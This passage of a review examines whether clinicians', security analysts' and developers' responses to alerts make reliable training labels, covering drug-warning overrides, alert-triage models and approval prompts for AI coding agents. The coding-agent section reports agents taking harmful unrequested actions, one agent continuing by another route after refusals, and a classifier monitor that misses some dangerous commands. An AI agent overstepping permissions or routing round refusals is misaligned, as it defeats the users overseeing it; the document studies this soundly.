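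The headline figure also depends on the reviewers' rules, as the table shows. When a doctor had promised monitoring or a new dose, the reviewers judged the override by how dangerous the pair of drugs was. They sent every override with one of the other two reasons on to the chart check, and counted it as appropriate even if the chart did not support it. By these rules, about two-thirds of the overrides were appropriate, but only 214 of the 496 (43%) passed both steps.

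Overrides that reviewers judge inappropriate do seem to be followed by harm more often. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts* gives the results of a study by Wong and colleagues in intensive care, where adverse drug events (injuries from medicines) followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones (odds ratio 6.14, confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). Some of that gap could arise because doctors make riskier choices for sicker patients, who are more likely to come to harm anyway. More than 80 of every 100 inappropriate overrides were not followed by an adverse drug event, so doctors get little feedback on these mistakes.

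### Overload or desensitisation

Alert fatigue could arise in two ways, which would leave different patterns in the log. On the overload account, clinicians get so many uninformative warnings during such complicated work that they can't pick out the ones that matter. On the desensitisation account, clinicians respond less to a particular warning the longer they have been seeing it.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both accounts on three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The records included about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug warnings. The researchers could not check each alert to see whether it was informative, so they counted repeats instead, meaning the same alert to the same clinician about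 the same patient within a year. Repeats made up about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings.

Neither the number of patients a clinician saw nor the number of visits affected how many reminders the clinician accepted. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that the clinician would accept a given reminder, and each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a 10% lower chance. If the first relationship holds across the whole range, a clinician who gets three more reminders per visit than a colleague accepts them about a third as often (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). For drug warnings, repeats had an effect of similar size, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings, so there was little room for a decline.

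To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues followed six reminders that the clinics introduced during the study. If people grow used to a warning, acceptance should peak early and then fall. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, showed that pattern. Acceptance probably fell because patients who came late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere.

The data therefore support overload from too many low-value warnings, not from too many patients. The case against desensitisation is weaker, since it rests on six reminders and no drug warnings. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* reports that overrides at a hospital rose over 18 months, and rose more among doctors who received more warnings. Desensitisation could explain this, but so could a logging error. The hospital appears to be the one in Seoul, where many warnings were wrongly logged as accepted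 when doctors removed an order and then entered it again. If doctors gradually stopped removing the order first, logged overrides would rise with no change in what patients received. *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (2019) followed a new pop-up about high blood pressure at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. The median time clinicians kept it open fell from ten seconds to six by the third month, perhaps because they read it faster or read less of it.

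Overload affects the labels in ways that a developer could easily overlook. A clinician's response to a warning depends partly on how many other warnings appeared beside it, which is unrelated to the danger to the patient. Responses also depend on earlier ones. Once a New York clinician had overridden a drug warning, the chance of overriding each later repeat was 99.9%. Ten rows in the log may therefore record only one judgment, and if it was wrong, the training data contains the same mistake ten times. The people under the heaviest load also contribute the most rows. At Duke, 5% of the clinicians saw 41% of all the pop-ups.

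### Models that predict overrides

If clinicians ignore most warnings, one remedy is to predict which ones they will ignore and stop showing them. *Improving patient safety through medical alert management* (Lee, Mejia and colleagues, 2010) presents an early filter of this kind. It predicted overrides from the past override rate, the range of that rate, and the number of cases behind it. On past records from a large network of children's hospitals and clinics, it filtered warnings with 91 to 96% accuracy, depending on the settings.

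That accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how often the clinicians overrode warnings. In the New York clinics, a program that always predicted an override would have been right more than 99% of the time and would have silenced every drug warning.

Later models use more information. Poly and colleagues' Taiwanese model predicts doctors' responses from the patient's sex, 822 groups of diagnoses, 262 groups of drugs, 29 departments and the identities of 227 doctors. Doctors at that hospital accepted far more warnings than doctors in New York did (just over half in neurology, the department that accepted the most), so the model's accuracy of at least 85% reflects real skill at prediction. But its inputs include no laboratory results and nothing about what happened to the patient afterwards.

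A model like this can predict well from facts about the person who receives the warning. *Chronology of prescribing error during the hospital stay* describes a small early model that predicted whether doctors would override pharmacists' alerts, and its most influential predictor was the ward. The more recent *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examines warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to clear the drugs. Clinicians accepted 70% of the warnings for the slowest group of patients and 61% for the intermediate group, a difference of nine percentage points. Acceptance varied more by specialty, from 96% in emergency medicine to 48% in family and internal medicine and 43% in rheumatology. Some of that variation may be medically justified, since the specialties treat different patients,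 but a model trained on acceptance would also use any variation that isn't.

Developers can make a filter cautious by setting a low threshold for hiding warnings. Graafsma and colleagues report that the Vanderbilt group's filter would have hidden a warning only if its predicted chance of acceptance was below 6%. Even among the warnings it would have kept, clinicians had accepted only 19%. Such a threshold protects warnings that clinicians accepted, but not ones they wrongly overrode.

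None of the ten studies in Graafsma and colleagues' review tested its model at another hospital. Two years later, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* still describes research on AI in decision support as dominated by single-site studies, though its literature search ended in March 2024. A model that relies on the identities of 227 Taiwanese doctors would need retraining before another hospital could use it. Even if a filter predicted overrides well at another hospital, that would show only that doctors there dismiss the same warnings.

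### What a perfect predictor would silence

Suppose a hospital's software issues 1,000 warnings and doctors override 600 of them, the same rate as in the Harvard-affiliated practices. If 31.8% of those overrides are inappropriate, as among the ones Slight and colleagues reviewed, about 191 are mistakes. A model that predicts every override correctly would silence all 600 warnings, including the 191 that doctors were wrong to dismiss. A model that silenced only the warnings doctors were right to dismiss would silence 409.

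| Filter | Warnings silenced | Silenced although reviewers thought doctors should heed them | Accuracy at predicting overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor of overrides | 600 | 191 | 100% |
| Silences only what doctors rightly dismissed | 409 | 0 | 81% |

The safer filter scores 19 points lower on accuracy because the test counts an error for each of the 191 warnings the filter keeps. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the filter that hides warnings about the dangerous prescriptions.

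The figure of 191 is only illustrative. The reviewed overrides came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, eight from each, and prescribers who dismiss nearly every warning may make more mistakes than their colleagues. But the number rises to about 341 if an override counts as appropriate only when the chart supports the doctor's reason.

A warning can affect care even when the doctor overrides it. In 43 cases in Slight and colleagues' sample, a doctor overrode the warning, promised to monitor the patient and then did so. Some of those doctors might have forgotten the test if no warning had appeared. This weakens a serious objection to the arithmetic above, that if the doctor was going to dismiss those 191 warnings anyway, hiding them changes nothing for the patients and saves the doctor 600 interruptions. The objection is nearly right for a perfect predictor over a short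 period.

More importantly, the model predicts how doctors respond to the current excess of warnings. If overload causes many of their mistakes, then removing the 409 poor warnings could lead doctors to heed some of the other 191. If they heeded even a quarter of those, they would reconsider about 48 more dangerous prescriptions for every 1,000 warnings. The perfect predictor prevents this benefit because it hides the 191 along with the rest.

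### Why a filter cannot see its own mistakes

Retraining the filter on new data makes the problem worse, because selective labels affect its two kinds of mistake differently. Doctors go on overriding a useless warning that the filter still shows, so the next version can learn to silence it. But if the filter silences an important warning, nobody sees it and no new labels arrive. In a design like Lee and colleagues', the warning's past override rate and the number of cases behind it would both stay at their last values.

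As a result, chance alone can remove useful warnings. Suppose doctors on every ward heed a certain warning 10% of the time, and the filter silences it on any ward where they have overridden it 20 times in a row. The chance of 20 overrides in a row is 0.9²⁰, so the warning soon disappears from about 12% of wards. The remaining wards face the same risk with each further batch of 20 warnings. After five batches, the warning has disappeared from 48% of wards, although doctors were as likely to heed it as before.

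Developers can strengthen this feedback loop by guessing how doctors would have responded when no response exists. Some logs count an unchanged order as a rejection of the warning. If the filter hides a warning and the order goes through, such a log records another rejection, even though the doctor never saw the warning. The next version of the filter will then estimate a higher probability that the warning is useless.

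Silencing a warning also stops the log from showing how staff respond to it as the hospital changes. At the Mayo Clinic, overrides of a pop-up about patients who lacked the right infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023. Al Wahsh and colleagues found no fault in the software, but the rise came around the time the clinic stopped requiring masks for everyone. A filter trained that spring might have learned to treat the pop-up as useless to staff. If it had then silenced the pop-up, the log couldn't have shown whether staff would heed it again once they were used to the new policy.

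As a partial safeguard, Poly and colleagues propose that the hospital email each doctor a weekly report of all alerts, including those the software withheld. The report could help doctors notice a dangerous prescription, though up to a week late, and it would provide new labels only if doctors replied. A hospital could instead keep showing a small random share of the alerts the software would otherwise withhold, to check its decisions.

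### Cutting warnings by other means

Hospitals still have reason to remove warnings, because most are poor and doctors would probably pay more attention to a smaller number of better ones. By the Seoul figures, removing enough irrelevant warnings that half of the remaining ones mattered would lower the criterion that makes a doctor right most often from 1.3 to 0. Doctors who adopted that criterion, with the same sensitivity as before, would heed about 83% of the relevant warnings, compared with 46%. This assumes that they notice the improvement and adjust to it fully, which may be optimistic.

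The best evidence comes from a randomised trial by Bakker and colleagues, which Graafsma and colleagues summarise. Intensive care units switched, in random order, to a system that showed only the interaction warnings considered relevant to intensive care. These warnings were chosen for their clinical relevance, not by predicting what doctors would click. The trial measured the drugs patients received, and the number of high-risk combinations fell by 12%.

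Hospitals that have trimmed their warnings without a trial report similar benefits. *Optimization of drug–drug interaction alert rules* (Simpao, Ahumada and Desai, 2015) describes how a children's hospital switched off irrelevant interaction warnings. Overrides became less frequent, and no serious safety events followed. According to Ancker and colleagues, the override rate among its pharmacists fell from 93% to 86%, so they still dismissed about six warnings in seven. Valley Children's, a hospital in California, has cut its alerts by more than half and the time staff spend on them by 55% over two years, according to Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026). Staff had been spending more than 140 hours a month on alerts. The time saved clearly benefits them, but it doesn't show that they read the remaining alerts more carefully.

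Override logs are useful for finding warnings that need attention, if someone then asks why people override them. Nurses at the Mayo Clinic dismissed 98% of the pop-ups about suicidal patients, and a filter trained on their responses would have suppressed these warnings. Al Wahsh and colleagues took the most-overridden alerts to a panel of more than thirty experts, who attributed the overrides of this one to its design. It appeared whenever a diagnosis such as depression was anywhere on the patient's list of problems, even if the patient had come in for something else, and it gave the nurse no action to take. Both faults can be fixed without turning the warning off.

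Machine learning can also help when its target is something other than the doctor's response. One of the two systems that Graafsma and colleagues found in hospital use flags probable prescription errors. At an Israeli hospital, it issued alerts on 0.4% of prescriptions, compared with 37.1% for the older rule-based software. Its alerts were clinically relevant 85% of the time, compared with 16% for the older software. Doctors changed what they were doing after 43% of its alerts, compared with 5.3% of the older software's.

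A Taiwanese system called MedGuard learned from 1.3 billion prescriptions which drugs usually go with which diagnoses, and it flags a drug that matches nothing in the patient's record. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025), some of whom work for the company that makes MedGuard, report in *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* that it issued alerts on 2.28% of prescriptions over a year and that doctors accepted 57% of those alerts. Accepting often meant adding a missing diagnosis to the record, so the acceptance rate is a weaker measure of safety than it seems. The rate also fell from 72% to 51% during the year, as more departments joined. A system that learns from prescriptions can still learn a bad prescribing habit if enough doctors share it.

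For allergy warnings, the label can come from the patient's own history. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* looks for evidence that a patient has already taken the drug without a reaction. A hospital can withdraw a warning on that evidence, even if every doctor so far has heeded it. If there is no such evidence, the hospital can keep the warning even if many hurried doctors have dismissed it.

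## Security alerts and models trained on analysts' verdicts

Analysts in a security operations centre monitor an organisation's computers for signs of intrusion. Detection software raises alerts, and an analyst looks into each one, then closes it as harmless or escalates it for further investigation. The software stores this verdict, so a developer can use it as a label, as they can with a doctor's response to a drug warning.

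*HESP* (2026) describes an alert about a surge of failed logins and errors on a web server. Someone may be trying stolen passwords or probing the database, but the cause could also be an authorised security scan, a routine health check or an administration page left open to the internet. Looking up the source in a database of known attackers can return "malicious" for three of these causes. Reading the administration page's settings would immediately confirm or rule out the last cause, but analysts will only check them if they have thought of that possibility.

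### Rare attacks and late answers

Real attacks are much rarer among security alerts than relevant warnings are among drug alerts. Reviewers in Seoul judged 7% of the drug warnings relevant, whereas *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. An analyst there who closed every alert unread would be right about 99.99% of the time. Even a detector that flagged 99% of the attack alerts and only 1% of the harmless ones would raise about 100 false alarms for each real attack. Analysts therefore get little practice at recognising real attacks.

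Analysts may also never learn which verdicts were wrong. Reviewers could check doctors' overrides against patients' charts, but an intruder tries to leave no such record. *CORTEX* (2025) quotes an IBM figure of 241 days to identify and contain a breach. Even after a breach is found, the mistaken verdict stays in the log as correct unless somebody traces the breach back to the alert that an analyst closed.

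Unlike drug interactions, attacks also change, because attackers adapt their methods to get past the defences. The defenders' own actions can change the right verdict too. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) point out in *REFINE* that an alert about a known threat may need escalation one month and be safe to dismiss the next, because the organisation has since blocked that threat at the edge of its network.

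### How AACT learns to close alerts

*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a system used at Sophos, a company that monitors other organisations' networks. AACT predicts whether an analyst would put a new alert into an investigation, which Sophos sends to the customer with suggested remedies. If analysts leave an alert out of an investigation, it immediately gets the label "benign".

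AACT first assigns the alert to one of about 4,000 categories of suspicious behaviour and picks out the accounts, computers and programs it names. It then calculates how often analysts investigated similar alerts:

investigation rate = alerts investigated ÷ alerts resolved

It does this for the past day, week and month, for the individual customer and across all customers. Suppose analysts investigated 2 of the last 200 unfamiliar sign-ins at a firm. That is a rate of 1%, so another such alert looks harmless. But if they investigated 3 of yesterday's 4 alerts about one account, that account's rate is 75%, and a new alert about it looks serious.

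A statistical model combines these rates with a few other facts, such as how long ago the category last appeared, to estimate the probability that an analyst would investigate. If the probability is below a chosen threshold, AACT closes the alert before anyone sees it. Otherwise the alert joins the analysts' queue with a score out of ten and the main reasons for it. Each new verdict updates the rates within five minutes, so AACT can respond to a change in analysts' behaviour without retraining.

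Most of the inputs describe what analysts did with similar alerts, and few describe the alert itself. Past verdicts are useful even on their own. On a public dataset of staged attacks, a simple rule based on how often each category had been malicious removed about 95% of all alerts and missed 12.4% of the attack alerts. AACT missed 9.0% while removing the same share.

Over six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Its false negative rate, the share of alerts deserving investigation that it wrongly closed, was 1.36%, or less than one alert per customer per week. In all but two of these cases, the same attack also set off other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Turcotte and colleagues trace both exceptions to alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

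### Attacks that both analyst and model miss

Sophos counts AACT's misses by sending analysts a sample of the alerts AACT would otherwise close, spread across the categories so that rare ones are included. An alert counts as a miss if an analyst investigates it. The sample largely solves the selective-labels problem that affects hospital filters. Sophos also removes AACT's own closures from the training data so that AACT doesn't learn directly from its own output.

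But the analysts who check AACT are the same ones it learned from. If the sample contains a real attack and the analyst closes it too, it counts as a correct closure. The 1.36% therefore excludes any miss that the analyst and model share, unless someone later corrects the verdict. The numbers below are invented to show how much this could matter.

| Alerts from real attacks | Number | Closed by the model | Misses the sample can reveal |
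|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts would investigate | 9,000 | 122 | 122 |
| Analysts would close as harmless | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |

The measured rate is 122 out of 9,000, or 1.36%, while the true rate is 922 out of 10,000, or 9.2%. A larger sample would not remove this difference. Nobody knows how many alerts belong in the second row at Sophos, but a model trained to imitate analysts will tend to close alerts for the attacks they overlook.

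Shared misses can still be discovered in other ways, as the two missed events were when someone reported them afterwards. Turcotte and colleagues write that customers report most mislabelled alerts, which analysts then correct before the next training run. But customers receive the investigations, so they can much more easily object to a needless one than notice an alert that an analyst closed. "Most" can also only mean most of the mistakes that somebody noticed.

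Corrections may come too late for the live system. If analysts wrongly close the first five alerts about a stolen account, that account's investigation rate is zero, and AACT becomes more likely to close the sixth. Turcotte and colleagues acknowledge that wrong verdicts can mislead the live system in this way. They suggest giving more weight to experienced analysts and to verdicts on which several analysts agree. That would reduce the effect of one analyst's mistake, but not of mistakes that all the analysts make. Planted test alerts with known answers could expose those shared mistakes. The staged attacks in the public dataset also had known answers, but the test was run on the assumption that analysts had labelled every alert correctly, so it couldn't measure shared mistakes.

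Turcotte and colleagues consider evasion a low risk, because an attacker would have to imitate harmless activity consistently enough to fool the analysts, and would more likely try to avoid triggering alerts. That is plausible if the attacker has to create the harmless pattern, but one may already exist. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, quote a manager whose language model kept flagging nightly backups as data theft, since both involve large encrypted transfers. Analysts would rightly dismiss such alerts, and a model trained on their verdicts would learn to do the same. Both the analysts and the model could then miss a thief who copied data out during the backup.

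A stricter rule for closing alerts could prevent some of these misses. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), an AI judge may close an alert only if the evidence shows a harmless explanation for the activity, or if the alert itself contains no sign of an attack. Searching for related threats and finding none is not enough. Human analysts could record which of these reasons they had for closing an alert. If analysts under pressure lean towards "no", as stressed and hurried people did in the Melbourne packing experiment, developers should give less weight to verdicts based on finding nothing than to verdicts based on finding the cause.

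### What stress surveys measure

The best-known measurements of stress in this field come from the US National Security Agency (NSA). *Cyber Operations Stress Survey (COSS)*, by Dykstra and Paul, describes a short questionnaire on which operators rate their fatigue and frustration before and after a cyber operation. The questionnaire also measures cognitive workload, the mental effort the work demands. The NSA collected 361 surveys from 126 operators at four sites.

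Paul's *Understanding Operator Fatigue, Frustration, and Cognitive Workload in Tactical Cybersecurity Operations* found that fatigue, frustration and workload all rose significantly over an operation. Paul and Dykstra's *Understanding Cognitive Stress in Tactical Cyber Operations* adds that fatigue and frustration begin to compound after five hours, but that operators "always pull through with performance". But operators rate their own performance on the questionnaire, and tired people are poor judges of that. These operators were also running tactical operations, which is different work from judging a queue of alerts.

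For alert triage, Ndichu and colleagues define the decline in accuracy over a shift as ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is an analyst's accuracy after t hours. But as evidence of this decline they cite what analysts and other practitioners say, not measured accuracy. Measuring it would require the correct verdicts for a sample of alerts from every part of the shift. Similarly, Sophos's experts accepted AACT's error rate partly because people mislabel more alerts as their workload grows, but Turcotte and colleagues give no human error rate.

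Thurner and colleagues cite interviews by Kokulu and colleagues (2019) in which practitioners complained less about false alarms than about conflicts within the organisation, such as managers focusing on metrics while analysts cared about usable tools and practical constraints. If the practitioners are right, reducing the number of alerts would leave an important source of pressure in place. An analyst whose manager counts closed alerts has a reason to close them quickly, even when most of them are worth reading.

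### Learning from changed verdicts

REFINE uses a language model to triage alerts according to a written guide. It produces the guide by comparing the model's decisions on 100 past alerts with analysts' verdicts and having a model rewrite the guide to correct the errors. It accepts only guides that escalate every alert the analysts escalated, and picks the most accurate of them. If no guide passes, all the alerts go to people. When accuracy drops, or a check finds a threat among the closed alerts, REFINE writes a new guide from the latest verdicts alone, because older ones may reflect outdated standards.

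Chen and colleagues treat inconsistent verdicts as differences in standards, not as noise. When similar alerts got different verdicts, REFINE instructs the model to look for a circumstance that explains the difference and write it into the guide. This makes sense if, for example, the alerts came from two computers and only one holds payroll data. But if one of the analysts was tired, the model may invent a reason for the mistaken verdict and add it to the guide as a rule. Chen and colleagues don't report how often their analysts disagreed, or why.

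Using only recent verdicts carries a similar risk. If overload makes analysts more willing to dismiss alerts, REFINE will treat the change as a new standard. The requirement to catch every threat does not prevent this, because "threat" here means an alert that an analyst escalated.

Chen and colleagues tested the guides on later alerts of four kinds. For three kinds, REFINE caught everything the analysts had escalated. For the fourth, suspicious programs, it caught 81%, only slightly more than the 77% the language model caught without a guide. Accuracy on one kind of password-theft alert fell from 91% to 54%, mainly because 88% of the later harmless alerts came from programs that had not appeared in the earlier ones. REFINE escalated many of these harmless alerts unnecessarily, which is a safer mistake than missing a real threat.

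### AI assistants in working centres

An AI assistant that drafts a verdict for an analyst to edit produces a more detailed record than a choice between closing and escalating an alert. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, deployed one in a university's security centre and compared its drafts with the reports that six analysts filed on 108 alerts. The analysts reused at least some of the text in 91% of cases but kept the verdict in only 67%. A developer who counted reused text as approval would overestimate how often the analysts agreed with the assistant's verdicts.

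When analysts changed the verdict, they made it less serious in 34 of 36 cases. The assistant had called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 concerned a service that makes a private computer reachable from the internet, which is normal on a network full of students' own devices. The assistant's tools couldn't supply that local knowledge, so these corrections may be valuable training data. But nobody independently checked the verdicts, and the same pattern would appear if analysts were too ready to close alerts. Analysts also deleted the assistant's expressions of doubt from 26 reports, and a model trained on the final versions would learn to sound more certain than the evidence justified.

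Banstola and colleagues found some signs that analysts were not over-relying on the assistant. Analysts wanted screenshots of the evidence before they trusted the drafts, and one caught a web address that the assistant had made up. They also knew that the assistant was experimental and that they used it at their own risk, which probably made them more careful.

Practitioners elsewhere are more worried. Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations, who rated over-reliance as the most serious risk in almost every interview and named time pressure and fatigue among its causes. One manager expected people to skip a review because the tool had worked well so far, and then to keep skipping it. A few practitioners admitted they don't always check the output. These interviews can't show how often this happens, but each unchecked approval adds a label that records the model's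 judgement under an analyst's name.

Most interviewees wanted language models to err towards false alarms and leave the final decision to people. This makes sense for a single alert, since a missed attack does far more harm than an unnecessary review. Across thousands of alerts, however, tired analysts would have more false alarms to dismiss and more reason to expect the next alert to be false.

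## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

Developers who use AI coding agents judge actions before they happen, whereas security analysts usually judge events that have already happened. A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software and runs commands on the developer's computer. For example, an agent asked to fix a failing test might generate a command to delete a folder of old files. It then pauses and shows the developer the command in a permission prompt. The developer can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts of that kind, or refuse.

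In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code prompts the user for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's documentation. A user can get dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day. Claude Code can log each answer as an accept or a reject, so the answers are easy to use as labels for whether the actions were safe.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

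Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how carefully people read approval prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no harm.

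Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the developer. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

If a tester had reviewed every command alongside the classifier, the two would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. The testers added little partly because they refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands it allowed may have looked more harmless to everyone.

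Blocking 89% of dangerous commands isn't impressive if the classifier also blocks many safe ones. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands it blocked in these sessions, but its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an earlier version on 10,000 actions from employees' real work, in which the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions.

Testers did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline resembles alert fatigue in hospitals and lapses of attention in long laboratory sessions, but it may partly reflect differences between testers. Anthropic says only that the dangerous prompt came "partway through" each session, not whether its position was random. If it came at a fixed time, the testers who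 had already answered 50 prompts would be the fastest clickers, who may have been careless from the start. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in each group.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and people whose own files are at risk may read more carefully. In the commentary *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, independent programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation make people careless, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

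Anthropic's data from real use is consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their own mode and may use the two modes for different work. Another limitation is that an AI model graded the harm.

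### Hurried and habitual approvals

The tester study did not vary deadlines, so it can't show how much worse people do in a hurry. The evidence on that comes from developers' own reports. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one interviewee described having three hours to deliver some code and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another said they often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. In the paper's survey of 107 respondents, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, and 34% said they had become less careful over time.

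Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, habit or delivery pressure, and that software shouldn't treat them on their own as evidence of what the user wants in future. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. The log would look the same whether "no" meant "don't run this command" or "don't do this at all".

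A company that wanted better labels might keep only those from careful developers, but it would have trouble identifying these developers. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

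Of the developers who were aware of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have mattered because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approvals without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

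Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to carelessly approve four of the riskier types of action, such as reading secret files or running destructive commands. All these figures are self-reported, so they probably understate how often developers approve actions carelessly.

### Commands and plans

In real use, developers approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts for individual actions. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that developers aren't reading the prompts. But the same developers reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They are willing to say no, which suggests that approval depends on the form of the question as well as the person.

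Several differences between plans and commands could explain this. A plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, and the developer sees it before the work starts. In Anthropic's documentation, the option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the developer say what to change. Rejecting a plan is therefore a normal step towards getting the right one, whereas refusing a command interrupts work in progress. Plans may also need changes more often than commands do, so the 39% doesn't measure attention.

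The approval rate covers only the prompts that still appear. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and 62% had at some point either bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to Anthropic's logging guide, Claude Code records later commands covered by such a rule as accepted, and a separate field shows that the decision was automatic. A developer who ignored that field could count one click as hundreds of approvals.

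### What a click is worth

A label is informative if people give it much more often to dangerous commands than to safe ones, or the reverse. The tester study shows how often people refuse dangerous commands, but Anthropic hasn't published how often they refuse safe ones. A reasonable assumption is 3%, because that is the overall refusal rate in real use, where nearly all commands are probably safe.

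| Answer | Safe commands | Dangerous commands | How much the answer separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval, all testers | 97% | 86.4% | 1.12 times as likely if safe |
| Refusal, all testers | 3% | 13.6% | 4.5 times as likely if dangerous |
| Approval, after 50 or more prompts | 97% | 95% | 1.02 times as likely if safe |
| Refusal, after 50 or more prompts | 3% | 5% | 1.7 times as likely if dangerous |

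Approvals carry almost no information here, and this doesn't depend on the 3% assumption. Even if testers never refused a safe command, an approval would be only 1.16 times as likely for a safe command as for a dangerous one (1 ÷ 0.864). Refusals carry some information, but the amount depends heavily on the assumption. If testers refuse only 1% of safe commands, a refusal is 13.6 times as likely for a dangerous command as for a safe one.

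Even so, most refused commands would be safe. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous. At the rates for all testers, developers would refuse about 14 of the dangerous commands and 2,997 of the safe ones. If a model were trained to treat every refused command as dangerous, more than 99% of its "dangerous" labels would be wrong, and the other 86 dangerous commands would be labelled safe. Refusals are more useful for choosing which commands an expert should examine.

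Taking a majority vote among more testers would make these labels worse, as it does whenever most people make the same mistake. A majority of eleven independent testers would approve a dangerous command more than 99.8% of the time. If a single refusal were enough to send a command for expert review, the eleven would catch about 80% of the dangerous commands, but they would also send 28% of the safe ones to review.

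It isn't clear whether long sessions add noise or bias. If people go on refusing 3% of safe commands throughout, their sensitivity falls from about 0.9 early on to 0.2 after 50 prompts, when they can barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones. But people who have stopped reading may refuse fewer commands, both safe and dangerous. If both kinds of refusal fall in the same proportion, sensitivity falls only to about 0.7, and most of the change is in the criterion, which rises from 1.4 to 2.0. Late refusals would then be rarer but as informative as early ones. Anthropic could settle this by publishing how often testers refused safe commands at each stage.

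Approvals can be more informative in other settings. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who judged every action approved 94.1% of the necessary ones and 40.3% of the unnecessary ones. They were 2.3 times as likely to approve a necessary action as an unnecessary one, and about ten times as likely to refuse an unnecessary action as a necessary one.

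The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and unnecessary actions were common. Any of these could have helped people reject the unnecessary actions, which aren't necessarily dangerous. The answers also change easily. Another group first set general rules for types of action, and mostly chose to have the assistant ask them each time. When it did ask, with the same wording, they approved 66.8% of the unnecessary actions. The two groups didn't see exactly the same prompts, because some people's rules had already approved or blocked certain actions, but this group's approval rate was higher for all seven actions.

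### Whether approvals train the reviewers

Some systems learn from users' permission decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes an assistant that predicts with 85.1% accuracy whether a user would share data, based partly on that user's past decisions. Those decisions came from a study with hypothetical scenarios, so they did not interrupt participants' work. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a coding agent that uses developers' decisions and feedback to learn when to check with them, and asks less often about work they trust it to do. If developers approve actions repeatedly because they are tired, those approvals could look very much like trust.

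Anthropic doesn't describe using approvals as training data in its published accounts of the auto mode classifier. The first version was a general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with written instructions about what to block and what counts as the user's consent. A quick check erred on the side of blocking, and the model then reasoned more carefully about anything flagged. The default model is now Claude Sonnet 5.

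Human refusals helped to test the classifier. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone too far and either an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of them. This is a sensible use of refusals, since people can check 52 cases by hand, but the set leaves out any dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody noticed later.

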